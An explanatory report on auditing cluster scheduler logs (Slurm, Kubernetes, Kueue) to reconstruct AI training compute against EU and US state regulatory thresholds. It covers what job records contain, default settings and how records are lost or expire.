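# Auditing cluster scheduler logs and job metadata to reconstruct the compute used to train an AI model

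## What an auditor has to count, and why job records might show it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) counted towards making an AI model. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication in the format computers use for fractional numbers. The European Union and several American states now use training compute to decide which models carry extra duties for their developers, so a regulator or auditor may have to check a developer's figure. The clusters on which companies train their models keep evidence of how much computing took place, mostly because many teams share the machines and someone has to allocate them and account for their use.

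### Clusters, jobs and checkpoints

A training cluster is a large set of computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. A node in an AI cluster commonly holds eight specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which do nearly all of the arithmetic. People normally submit each program, with a request for a number of chips, to a cluster scheduler such as Slurm, which assigns machines to the programs waiting to run. Each run of a program is a job, and the scheduler stores a job record listing who submitted it, the project, the chips allocated, the start and end times, and the outcome.

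Developing a large model takes many jobs. The developer first runs many small experiments to choose the model's design and data mixture. The next stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). Pretraining can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of the hardware will fail in that time. The training program therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from which training can resume or a new model can start. After a crash, a new job starts from the last checkpoint and repeats any work done since it was saved. Post-training follows pretraining and consists of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. Other jobs generate synthetic training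 data or test the model. All these jobs leave records in the same database as jobs for other models.

### From chip-hours to operations

The hardware formula turns such records into an estimate:

training compute = sum over jobs of (chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's theoretical maximum rate. Utilisation is the share of that rate that a job achieves on useful model operations. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The European Commission (2025) gives essentially this formula in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission says to apply it separately to each period in which the number of chips stayed constant, then add up the results.

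In one of the annex's examples, an unnamed language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to its model card (the developer's published fact sheet). A GPU-hour is one AI chip allocated for one hour, whether or not it was busy. The Commission multiplies the GPU-hours by the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, assumes 50% utilisation, and gets about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate is proportional to the assumed utilisation, so if the true figure were 35%, the model would have taken 30% less compute than estimated.

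A job record supplies the first two terms, chips and seconds. The third, peak speed, comes from the manufacturer's data sheet once the auditor knows the type of chip. The auditor also has to know which number format the program used, because an H100's peak is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for the 16-bit numbers behind the 989 trillion figure, and the Commission wants all operations counted equally whatever their precision. The record does not include utilisation or a reliable statement of the job's purpose. The closest thing to a statement of purpose is the project code, meaning any label that assigns a job to a purpose or budget, but its accuracy depends on the person who typed it.

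Records that don't show utilisation or purpose can still set an upper limit on training compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, calls estimating a customer's total compute use "compute accounting", and notes that no single workload can have used more than this total. At 100% utilisation, which is impossible in practice, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2.8 million H100-hours at the 16-bit peak, or 1.4 million at the 8-bit peak. A developer whose complete records show fewer hours than that on such chips cannot have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model on them. At the Commission's 50% utilisation and the 16-bit peak, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 5.6 million hours, or roughly 23 days on 10,000 chips. The limit does not hold if the developer had a second cluster that the auditor didn't know about.

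The other common method uses no data from the cluster. For some dense large language models, in which every parameter (or weight) is used to process every token, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter per token to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, another of the Commission's examples, comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Both inputs are the developer's unverified claims unless someone inspects the model and the data.

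The two methods start from different evidence, so each can serve as a check on the other, but only if the auditor's utilisation figure does not come from the developer's parameter and token counts. If the auditor calculates utilisation by dividing the FLOP implied by those counts by the FLOP the chips could have performed at peak, the hardware formula will return the developer's own claim. The division can still expose an implausible claim, since an implied utilisation of 5% or 110% would need explaining.

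### What the European rules count

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to be a model "with systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice must include the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it.

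Under the guidelines' general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning, and the compute used to train any existing weights that the developer started from or merged into the model. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even for output the developer rejected. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

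A developer may leave out evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), exploratory research from which only human know-how carries over, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results are thrown away. The developer may also leave out the training of a separate reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train the new one. Within the main run, programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later, and this recomputation need not count either.

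A job record alone may not show an auditor whether the job counts. Suppose a developer runs two data-generation jobs on successive nights, each on 500 chips for ten hours. The first night's output is heavily filtered and then used for training, while the second night's turns out to be useless and nobody trains on it. All of the first job counts and none of the second does, yet the two records could be identical except for the date, because the jobs differ only in what happened to their output after both had ended.

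The annex puts failed pretraining runs on neither list, so their treatment is less clear. The general rule seems to exclude weight updates lost in a crash, because they contributed nothing to the released model. But the hardware formula multiplies by the "total duration of use", which on its face includes the time spent on those updates. A developer could probably defend either reading, provided it recorded which one it chose.

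Developers may estimate compute by any method, as long as they document their assumptions and the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true value is 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. An auditor who finds a discrepancy of 20% has not found a breach. The annex does not require job records. The closest it comes is describing the hardware method as "tracking" GPU usage.

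### What the American states count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025. According to Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

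The New York State Senate's earlier text of the RAISE Act calculated the cost of "the final training run" at average cloud rates, so an auditor would have had to decide which run was the final one. The original law combined 10²⁶ operations with a cost of more than $100 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), dropped the cost test and adopted California's approach. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

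New York's definition is much shorter than the Commission's annex and settles fewer questions. It explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data, small experiments or failed runs. The singular in "the original training run" suggests that abandoned attempts are excluded, but that is an inference from one noun. The text gives no estimation method or margin of error, and it does not name job records as evidence. It also applies to developers who have started training and intend to pass 10²⁶, when most of the job records do not yet exist. The count covers modifications to "a preceding foundation model". On a plain reading, a company that builds on someone else's model must therefore add compute that its own cluster never performed.

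### A wider count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that narrow definitions invite gaming. Their main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model cheaply on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". They note that the much-quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the compute for DeepSeek-R1, which the developers partly distilled into V3. Their first principle is therefore to count everything the developer spends upstream of the final system, including discarded branches and recomputation.

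Developers do not have to count openly available resources that already existed. Regulators may want to deny this exemption for anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months, because otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and continue from it with the count reset to zero. Developers also do not have to count work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The remaining principles allow reasonable estimates, require itemised reports, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and call for regular updates to the standards.

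| Kind of compute | European Commission | California and New York definition | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | In | In | In, unless only for risk reduction |
| Abandoned training runs | On neither list | No mention | In |
| Exploratory experiments | Out, if only know-how carries over | No mention | Grey area |
| Non-public synthetic data | In, with rejected samples; failed experiments out | No mention | In |
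| Training a teacher model | Out | No mention | In |
| Recomputation to save memory | Out | No mention | In |

The European Commission's draft guidelines, which Casper and colleagues compared with their own proposal, counted the compute of teacher models. The final guidelines exclude it, except for the compute a teacher uses to generate non-public training data. European policy therefore now has the gap that worried Casper and colleagues most.

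The itemised report is the most useful of the seven principles for an auditor. Each activity would have its own entry, with a description, a purpose, the calculation and a justification for any exemption. An auditor can check job records against such a list far more easily than against a single total. A wide count also avoids some of the hard questions about purpose, since most jobs in the project are counted regardless. But the exemption for risk reduction still depends on why the developer ran a job, and no field in a scheduler's records could prove that.

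### Who could ask for the records in late 2026

The Commission has the strongest powers. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can demand the developer's required documentation or "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance. The article does not name job records, but the phrase looks wide enough to cover them if the dispute is whether a model crossed 10²⁵. If the developer's answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* page provides for evaluations by independent experts, with access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. That access probably does not include a right to query the scheduler's database directly.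 The Commission would more likely receive a copy prepared by the developer, who could be fined if it was incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same 10²⁶ definition and requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", but may insist on review at its own premises and forbid copying.

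The audit, however, covers the developer's safety framework, transparency reports and internal controls. Compute matters only in defining a frontier model. This is somewhat circular, because a company that has undercounted the compute for all its models and believes itself below 10²⁶ will not hire an auditor who could find the error. The auditor of an admitted frontier developer might still ask for job records to check whether a second model should have had a transparency report. State officials would see little of the result, since no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report, as DLA Piper (2026) points out.

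New York requires no audit, but its new office within the Department of Financial Services may add reporting requirements by regulation, which could include compute figures.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 carries the least force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it calls on each company to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls on model behaviour work. The National Law Review describes it as a one-page voluntary document that sets no penalties, auditor qualifications or testing methods. An auditor under the accord will see job records only if the company agrees to show them.

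## What Slurm records about a job

An auditor with access to job records will usually have an export from the scheduler's database. The data it can contain depends on how the cluster's administrators configured Slurm, perhaps years before the audit.

### From submission to stored record

Suppose an engineer submits a pretraining job with Slurm's `sbatch` command. The command names a batch script, a short text file that starts the training program. The request goes to slurmctld, Slurm's control daemon (a program that runs permanently in the background). slurmctld queues the job, picks nodes once enough are free, and starts the script on them.

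slurmctld usually sends messages about the job to a second daemon, slurmdbd, which writes them to a MySQL or MariaDB database, according to *Accounting and Resource Limits*, a guide from Slurm's developer, SchedMD. Several clusters can report to the same database. slurmctld also keeps a record of the job in memory, but by default it may clear that record five minutes after the job finishes, according to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual for Slurm's main configuration file.

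After that, the database may hold Slurm's only copy of a job's record. A site can have slurmctld write a second, more basic record of each finished job to a text file or another server. This is off by default, and SchedMD calls it "probably redundant" where the main database is in use, but an auditor could compare the two records.

People read the database with a command called `sacct`. Its defaults suit an engineer checking today's jobs but would miss most of a year's. According to SchedMD's *sacct*, the command's manual, a plain query returns only jobs since midnight on the local cluster, and an ordinary user gets only their own. Options widen each of these limits, so an auditor should ask for the exact command behind any export. Queries that would return more than 3 GiB fail, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual for the database daemon. A large developer may therefore have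 to export in pieces, and a missing week between two pieces is easy to overlook.

Slurm records one primary entry for each job and a separate entry for each of its steps. A step is one launch of a program inside the job. Steps run on chips already allocated to the job, so adding step entries to job entries counts the same hours twice.

### Reading a record

Here is an invented record with the fields that matter most to an audit.

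```
User            mchen
UID             20417
Account         lm-core
AssocID         312

JobName         m7-pre-b
WCKey           m7
Comment
QOS             high

AllocTRES       billing=24576,cpu=24576,gres/gpu=2048,mem=512T,node=256
NodeList        gpu[0001-0256]
Start           2026-03-04T16:00:00
End             2026-03-11T04:00:00
Elapsed         6-12:00:00
ConsumedEnergy  0

SubmitLine      sbatch --nodes=256 --gpus-per-node=8 --wckey=m7 pretrain.sh
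WorkDir         /proj/m7/run-b
StdOut          /proj/m7/logs/%x-%j.out
Container

JobID           481207
State           COMPLETED
Restarts        2
SLUID           sK4T9Q2M
OriginalSLUID   sK4T9Q2M
```

The first four lines identify who ran the job. User is a login name and UID is the operating system's number for it. If an automated pipeline submits jobs under its own login, these lines identify the pipeline rather than a person. Account is the budget that the job ran under. AssocID points to an association, which is Slurm's term for a registered combination of cluster, account, user and, optionally, partition (a named group of nodes). Administrators can make Slurm refuse jobs without a valid association, but this check is off by default. The submission command further down has no account option, so Slurm used the engineer's default account unless the batch script set one. If it used the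 default, "lm-core" is not evidence that anyone considered which budget this job belonged to.

The next four lines relate to the job's purpose. JobName is free text. WCKey (workload characterization key) is an arbitrary label that groups work across accounts. QOS (quality of service) is a class of job with its own priority and limits. The comment is blank, which may mean that nobody wrote one or that the site does not store comments. "m7-pre-b" looks like the second pretraining run of a model called M7, but that reading of the abbreviation is a guess.

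AllocTRES lists the trackable resources Slurm allocated to the job: 256 nodes with 24,576 processor cores, 512 terabytes of memory and 2,048 GPUs. Elapsed is six days and twelve hours, or 156 hours, so the job used 2,048 × 156 = 319,488 GPU-hours. If the chips were H100s, the job could have performed at most 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at their peak 16-bit rate.

The GPU type needs checking, because the entry gives only the number of GPUs. Slurm can also keep a separate count for each type, but if a site tracks both the general and typed counts, the typed count includes only jobs that explicitly requested that type. SchedMD warns that if a site tracks only typed counts, a job that requested GPUs without specifying a type may be recorded under a type it did not receive. NodeList is a safer way to identify the type, because an auditor can match node names such as "gpu[0001-0256]" to purchase records or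 a hardware inventory, provided the names have not been reassigned to new machines since.

ConsumedEnergy records a job's energy use in joules. A value of zero for a week-long job on 2,048 GPUs almost certainly means the site never switched on energy collection. Where sites do collect it, readings generally cover a whole node, so the figure represents the job's energy use alone only if no other job shared its nodes. The Exclusive field helps to show whether any did.

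Several fields describe what the job ran. SubmitLine has the full command the engineer typed, WorkDir has the directory the job ran in, and StdOut has the pattern for the output file's name, where `%x` stands for the job name and `%j` for the job number. The output file itself is not in the database, but an auditor can work out where to look for it, and a training program's output often includes step counts and speeds. Container would hold the path to a packaged software environment if the job had requested one through Slurm.

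The last five lines are the most likely to cause a large error. By default, Slurm may put a batch job back in the queue after a node fails, and the new run keeps the old job number. Restarts is 2, so job 481207 ran three times. A plain `sacct` query shows only the latest record for a job number, but the `--duplicates` option also shows the earlier ones. If the first two runs lasted 61 and 83 hours on the same number of GPUs, the total is 614,400 GPU-hours, and the latest record accounts for 52% of it.

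Each run has its own SLUID, a unique identifier that changes when Slurm requeues, restarts or resizes a job. OriginalSLUID stays the same through a resize, so it connects the pieces of a job that gained or lost nodes while running. But it changes on a requeue, so it cannot connect the three runs here. To connect those runs, the auditor needs the job number, the user and the submission times. The job number alone is not quite enough, because Slurm restarts its numbering when it reaches the maximum (about 67 million by default). SchedMD notes that a requeue resets the submission time, so the latest record no longer shows when the engineer first submitted the job.

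None of this helps if the engineer responded to the crash by submitting a new job. Slurm gives that job its own number and a Restarts value of 0, and treats it as unrelated to the job that crashed.

### What an administrator has to switch on

The invented cluster records more than Slurm does by default. A fresh installation keeps no accounting records, and several of the most useful fields stay empty even after an administrator turns accounting on.

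| Evidence | Default | Setting that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Any job accounting | Off | `AccountingStorageType` |
| User, account, job name, times, nodes, submission command | Kept once accounting is on | `nojobs` stops it |
| Number of GPUs | Not tracked | `AccountingStorageTRES` |
| WCKey | Not tracked | `TrackWCKey`, in both configuration files |
| User's comment | Not stored | `job_comment` |
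| Batch script | Not stored | `job_script` |
| Environment variables at submission | Not stored | `job_env` |
| Paths of output files | Stored | `no_stdio` leaves them out |
| Energy readings | Not collected | `AcctGatherEnergyType` |

Slurm tracks processor cores, memory and nodes by default, but it treats a GPU as a "generic resource" and leaves all generic resources disabled until an administrator lists them. On a cluster that allocates whole nodes, the administrator may not have needed to list GPUs. The auditor can then multiply the number of nodes by the number of GPUs in each. This gives the right count for jobs that had their nodes to themselves, but too high a count for jobs that shared them. A related setting, `no_consume`, makes Slurm print a zero for the number of GPUs even when it has allocated some.

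If an administrator enables WCKeys for the database daemon but not in the main configuration file, Slurm attributes every job to its default WCKey. The WCKey column is then filled in for every job but doesn't reliably show which project the job belonged to. An auditor who finds the same key on all of a user's jobs should check the configuration before concluding that the user worked on one project.

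The batch script is probably the best evidence Slurm can hold of a job's purpose, since it normally contains the command that starts the training program. The auditor can retrieve it only by job number, and only if the site was storing scripts when the job ran. Slurm stores only the script itself, so if the script calls a Python program that reads its settings from another file, the database contains neither the program nor the settings file, and the developer may have changed both since the job ran.

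### Checkpoints have no field

Slurm has more than a hundred fields for a job, but none for a checkpoint, a dataset or a model. It can start a program without information about what the program reads or writes. A checkpoint's path can reach the database only within the submission command, the stored script, an environment variable or the name of a directory.

In the invented record, the directory `/proj/m7/run-b` suggests where the checkpoints went, but nothing shows where the run started from. If the engineer had typed `--load /proj/m6/final` after the script's name, the auditor would know that M7 began as a copy of M6 and that M6's training compute belongs in the count. Training programs often have an option to resume from the latest checkpoint in a directory. If the command contains only that option, the auditor has to use the files or the program's output to establish which checkpoint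 was the latest when the job started.

### Allocation, use and billing

Slurm's field names can obscure the difference between holding hardware and using it. SchedMD describes CPUTime as "time used" but defines it as elapsed time multiplied by the number of processor cores, so a job that sat idle for a week would have the same CPUTime as one that kept the same number of cores busy all week.

GPUs can sit idle inside a running job for ordinary reasons. By default, when one process of a job step crashes, Slurm leaves the others running. In a large training run, the remaining processes may then wait for the crashed one until somebody notices or the job reaches its time limit. A suspended job also keeps its GPUs, and Slurm records the suspended time in a separate Suspended field.

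When Slurm tracks GPUs, it also tracks GPU memory (`gpumem`) and how busy the GPUs were (`gpuutil`). If the site gathers usage data from running jobs, `gpuutil` can reveal an idle job. It does not measure utilisation in the sense used in the hardware formula, because a GPU usually counts as busy whenever any program is running on it, even at a small fraction of its peak arithmetic rate.

Billing figures are an even less direct measure of compute. The AllocTRES line in the invented record begins with "billing=24576", which equals the number of processor cores and is twelve times the number of GPUs. That is the usual result where nobody has set billing weights. When Sgaravatto (2025) asked on the Slurm users' mailing list whether the default calculation left GPUs out, another user confirmed that it did. Sgaravatto proposed weights of 10 for an H100 and 5 for an L40S, a cheaper Nvidia chip.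 Administrators set such weights separately for each partition, as SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* explains, so the same GPU-hour can be billed at different rates on one cluster.

A QOS can then scale the result by a usage factor. With a factor of 2, each second counts twice. With a factor of 0, SchedMD says the job "would add no timed usage". A factor of 0 is an ordinary way to let people use spare capacity without charging them for it. An administrator described a "scavenger" service that worked this way in a 2014 SchedMD support ticket, *AccountingStorageEnforce=safe ignores UsageFactor*. Such a service would be well suited to generating synthetic data, which divides into small independent jobs, and much of that compute would count towards the model under the European rules.

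The usage factor does not seem to change the underlying job records. In SchedMD's *UsageFactor to effect Accounting*, a ticket from 2016, a Slurm developer wrote that the factor changed the usage counted towards limits but not the numbers from `sacct` or from `sreport`, which produces summaries. Slurm changes every year, so this behaviour may have changed since. An auditor could test it by running a one-hour job under a QOS with a usage factor of zero and checking whether both tools report the hour.

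Slurm also keeps a usage figure for deciding whose job should run next, which by design gives less weight to older use. With the default half-life of seven days, 1,000 hours of use count as 500 after one week and about 60 after four. A developer who takes this figure from a dashboard and reports it as a project's total could be wrong by a factor of ten or more without intending to mislead. The auditor should ask for each job's allocated GPUs and elapsed seconds, and multiply the two independently.

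### Missing records

The `nojobs` setting lets a site enforce limits on its users without storing any information about jobs. SchedMD suggests it for sites that want limits but "don't really care about utilization". An empty database is therefore not evidence that such a cluster was idle. The configuration file shows only whether the setting is on now, so the auditor also needs the file's change history to learn whether it was on earlier.

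Records can disappear by accident too. When slurmdbd stops responding, slurmctld queues its messages and delivers them later. The queue has a limit, by default 10,000 messages or the following number, whichever is greater:

queue limit = 2 × maximum number of jobs in memory + 4 × number of nodes

For a cluster of 1,250 nodes with eight GPUs each (10,000 GPUs in total) and Slurm's default maximum of 10,000 jobs, the limit is 25,000 messages. Once the queue is full, slurmctld starts dropping messages. A cluster running thousands of short experiments could reach the limit much sooner than one running a single enormous job, which would take a long time to reach it.

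In *Tunable to set behavior when dbd.msgs is at capacity*, Senator (2018) told SchedMD that staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory had found this behaviour in a test cluster. About two weeks later, Senator wrote that it appeared to be happening on a secure production cluster too, where jobs had incorrect or unknown end times that made the laboratory's oversight reports wrong. Senator argued that, for Los Alamos, losing records was at least sometimes worse than not running jobs. SchedMD responded in version 20.02 by offering a choice between discarding messages and shutting slurmctld down. A developer who expects an audit has a reason to choose the shutdown.

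If a job's end message is lost, the job appears never to have finished. Elapsed time is one of the two numbers the auditor multiplies, so the auditor has to find the true end time somewhere else, such as in the program's own output. Plazonic (2017), in *slurmdbd agent queue is full*, posted a log from a maintenance period with many lines reading "agent queue is full, discarding request". An auditor can search slurmctld's logs for that phrase and use the dates to identify which weeks of the database to distrust.

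Sites that batch their database writes for speed risk a much smaller loss if slurmdbd crashes, typically about a second's worth of uncommitted data.

### How long the records last

By default, Slurm never deletes or archives job records. If an administrator sets a deletion period but doesn't turn on archiving, Slurm deletes old records without keeping a copy. Many administrators want a deletion period because a large database slows down queries and upgrades.

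The sample configuration in SchedMD's manual deletes job records from the database after 12 months, and deletes job steps and node events, such as periods of downtime, after one month. It archives the jobs and node events but not the steps. An auditor needs the node events to check that jobs, idle time and downtime add up to the cluster's full capacity. A site with this configuration could have a year of job records in its database but only a month of node events, so the auditor would need the archive files to check earlier months.

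In *not enough job data stored in slurm database* (2023), Huang, at Washington University in St. Louis, wanted two years of job data but found none for early 2022. The site used the same deletion periods as the sample configuration, but its archiving line was inactive. SchedMD's support staff replied that they could not recover the jobs without another backup.

Twelve months is a short retention period for reconstructing training compute. With the sample settings, Slurm deletes expired records at the start of each month, so an auditor who arrives in March 2028 will find no individual record of a job that ended before March 2027. Some of the pretraining for a model released in late 2027 could predate March 2027, and the early experiments and data generation almost certainly would.

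Some evidence can outlast the job records. Slurm keeps usage totals for each cluster, association, QOS and WCKey under a separate deletion period, which is 24 months in the sample configuration. If the site tracked GPUs, these totals could still be used to set an upper limit on an account's GPU use, but not to divide that use between two models that shared the account. Archive files are better because an administrator can load them into a separate copy of the database and query them as usual. However, Slurm saves them in `/tmp` by default, and many systems clear that directory automatically.

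Slurm used to keep stored batch scripts for exactly as long as the job records they belonged to. In *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, Nielsen (2025) told SchedMD that this discouraged his site from storing scripts. His department at the Technical University of Denmark keeps every job record back to "day zero", so it would have had to keep every script too. He wanted to keep scripts for about seven days, to help users with failed jobs, and guessed that most sites had no use for them after a few weeks.

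SchedMD added separate deletion periods for scripts and environment variables in Slurm 26.05. The release notes do not mention them, according to Nielsen's message to other administrators, *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*. More sites may now store scripts, since the database no longer has to grow forever if they do. But if those sites keep scripts for only weeks, an auditor who arrives a year later will find a record of the job's chips and hours without the commands that explained them. A developer can prevent this by setting the script period to match the job period, or by archiving scripts before deletion, which Slurm does automatically if the site already archives its jobs.

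## What Kubernetes and developers' own job trackers record

Many AI developers run their clusters on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers (packages that hold a program and the software it depends on). Some run Slurm on top of it, and the auditor can then use Slurm's database as usual. Without Slurm, the auditor can find most of the same facts, but they are spread across several places, and Kubernetes discards some of them within an hour.

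### Why Kubernetes has no job ledger

Google engineers created Kubernetes mainly to keep online services running. A user describes what should be running, and programs called controllers start and stop containers until the cluster matches the description. Controllers use the cluster's current state and hardly any of its history. Kubernetes stores the state in a database called etcd. By default, it sends etcd a request every five minutes to delete old versions of that state, according to *kube-apiserver*, the manual for the server that handles requests to the cluster.

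To train a model, an engineer typically creates an object called a Job. A controller then creates the Job's Pods, each of which holds one or more containers and runs on a single node. If a Pod fails, the controller starts another, as Kubernetes' *Jobs* explains. Here is a shortened, invented record of one Pod out of 128 in a job:

```
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: m7-pre-c-17-x8k2p
  namespace: lm-core
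  labels:
    batch.kubernetes.io/job-name: m7-pre-c
    kueue.x-k8s.io/local-queue-name: training
    project: m7
spec:
  serviceAccountName: pipeline
  nodeName: gpu-0412
  containers:
  - image: registry.internal/trainer:2.8
    args: ["--config", "m7.yaml", "--resume", "latest"]
    resources:
      limits:
        nvidia.com/gpu: 8
status:
  phase: Succeeded
  startTime: "2026-05-08T09:00:00Z"
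  containerStatuses:
  - state:
      terminated:
        finishedAt: "2026-05-11T07:00:00Z"
```

The namespace, `lm-core`, is a division of the cluster, often one per team. Labels are free-form pairs of a name and a value. Software added the first two here, but "project: m7" is present only because a person or a template added it. As in Slurm, the record has no field for a checkpoint, and the arguments don't show which checkpoint was the latest. A full Pod record also lists the storage volumes the Pod mounted, which narrows the search for the checkpoint.

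Nothing in the record identifies the engineer. The service account, `pipeline`, is the identity the program uses to make requests to the cluster, and it may have no connection with the person who submitted the Job. The auditor needs the audit log to find that person.

### The audit log

Every request to create, change or delete an object goes through the API server, which can log it. Kubernetes' *Auditing* defines four levels of detail. At the None level, the server logs nothing. Metadata covers the user, the time, the action and the object. Request adds the contents of the request, and RequestResponse adds the server's reply. An administrator chooses levels by writing a policy, a list of rules in which the first to match a request sets its level. Without a policy file the server logs nothing, and with one it skips any request that matches no rule, according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver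 Audit Configuration (v1)*.

An audit log entry at the Metadata level for a new Job identifies the submitter but does not include the number of GPUs. Even in a more detailed log, an auditor has to match Pod records to Job records, because the engineer's request creates the Job and the controller then creates the Pods under its own account. An auditor who searches only for new Pods will find the controller listed as the creator for every training run.

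The sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation logs requests about Pods in full but leaves Jobs to a catch-all rule at the Metadata level. For the invented run, the auditor would get the engineer's name from the Job entry and the GPU request from the Pod entries, and could connect the two through the job-name label. The policy logs updates to a Pod's status only as metadata, so the log omits the start and finish times they contain. The auditor could still estimate the Pod's duration from when the updates were made. Those updates normally come from the node's own account, which also identifies the machine.

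The log can have gaps. When the server sends events to a remote service, by default it holds up to 10,000 in memory and drops any beyond that. When it writes to a local file, by default it makes requests wait until it has written the entry. The server also counts events lost to errors, and an auditor should ask for that count along with the log.

A common piece of security advice could do more damage than either. Datadog's *Logs for API server audits should be retained for 30 days* recommends keeping audit logs for at least 30 days by setting `--audit-log-maxage` to 30 or another suitable number. But that setting is a maximum age, and the server deletes older files. A site that follows the advice literally, without copying the files elsewhere, would lose the entry for the start of a three-month pretraining run two months before the run ended.

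### Events, Jobs and Pods expire

Kubernetes also produces "events", short notices such as "Created pod" or "Job suspended" that resemble a job history. Engineers investigating a crash often look at them first, but the API server keeps them for only one hour by default. Red Hat's OpenShift, a commercial version of Kubernetes, keeps them for three hours. Red Hat's *RFE*, a feature request from around 2023, came from a customer who wanted that period shortened because events were filling etcd. Kubernetes' *Events* describes them as "best-effort, supplemental data".

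Job and Pod objects last longer. By default, a finished Job stays in the cluster until someone deletes it, which normally deletes its Pods too. Kubernetes advises users to set a time limit after which the cluster deletes a finished Job automatically, because finished Jobs and Pods can pile up and overload the cluster, according to *KEP-592*, the feature's design document. The UK's Ministry of Justice runs a routine on its cloud platform that deletes completed jobs whose owners set no limit.

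Administrators can limit how long every finished Job is kept, according to Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs*. Extending the limit after it has expired may not prevent the Job's deletion, even if the server reports that the change succeeded. A developer who receives a demand for records should therefore export the Job objects immediately rather than rely on extending the limit.

Pods can also disappear before their Job does. Kubernetes starts to remove finished Pods when their number in a cluster exceeds a threshold, which is 12,500 according to Tenable's *1.3.1 Ensure that the --terminated-pod-gc-threshold argument is set as appropriate*, a security checklist item. Ten jobs that each place one Pod on every node of a 1,250-node cluster would reach that threshold.

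In rare cases a record disappears while the program is still running. If someone force-deletes a Pod, the API server removes the record without waiting for the node to confirm that the program has stopped. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* warns that the program may continue to run indefinitely. Readings from the chips would probably still show the activity.

### What Kueue adds

Kubernetes alone has nothing quite like Slurm's queue, so AI clusters often add one. Kueue, an open-source add-on, holds each job until its team's quota has room. Kueue's *Concepts* describes a ClusterQueue, which governs a pool of hardware, and a LocalQueue, through which one team submits jobs to the ClusterQueue. In an early example from Kubernetes (2022), a LocalQueue called "training" in the namespace "team-ml" submits jobs to a ClusterQueue called "research-pool".

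Kueue creates a Workload object for each Job, the closest thing in Kubernetes to a Slurm job record. The Workload lists the number of Pods, the container image and arguments, and the chips that each Pod requested, according to Kueue's *Workload*. Kueue multiplies each Pod's requests by the number of Pods to get the job's total. It also records how often it has evicted the job and why. A Workload carries its Job's unique identifier, and Pods carry the names of their queues. Kueue's *Labels and Annotations* suggests using these names to add up usage.

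Queue names are weak evidence of a job's purpose, however. Administrators can have Kueue assign a default queue when the user doesn't choose one, and a team may well send evaluation jobs to a queue called "training". Kueue also has an annotation (a note attached to an object) that marks a group of Pods as serving a model. Even when this annotation is accurate, it doesn't establish whether the compute should count toward training, because the served model may be generating synthetic training data.

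By default, Kueue does not copy a Job's labels to the Workload, so "project: m7" would be missing there. It can copy annotations such as a billing code if an administrator lists them, but it does not update the copy when the original changes. An auditor with both the Job and the Workload could compare them and ask about any difference.

Kueue keeps Workloads indefinitely by default, according to its *Setup garbage-collection of workload*, although the sample settings there delete them an hour after the job finishes. Even with the default, deleting a Job normally deletes its Workload, because the Workload belongs to the Job.

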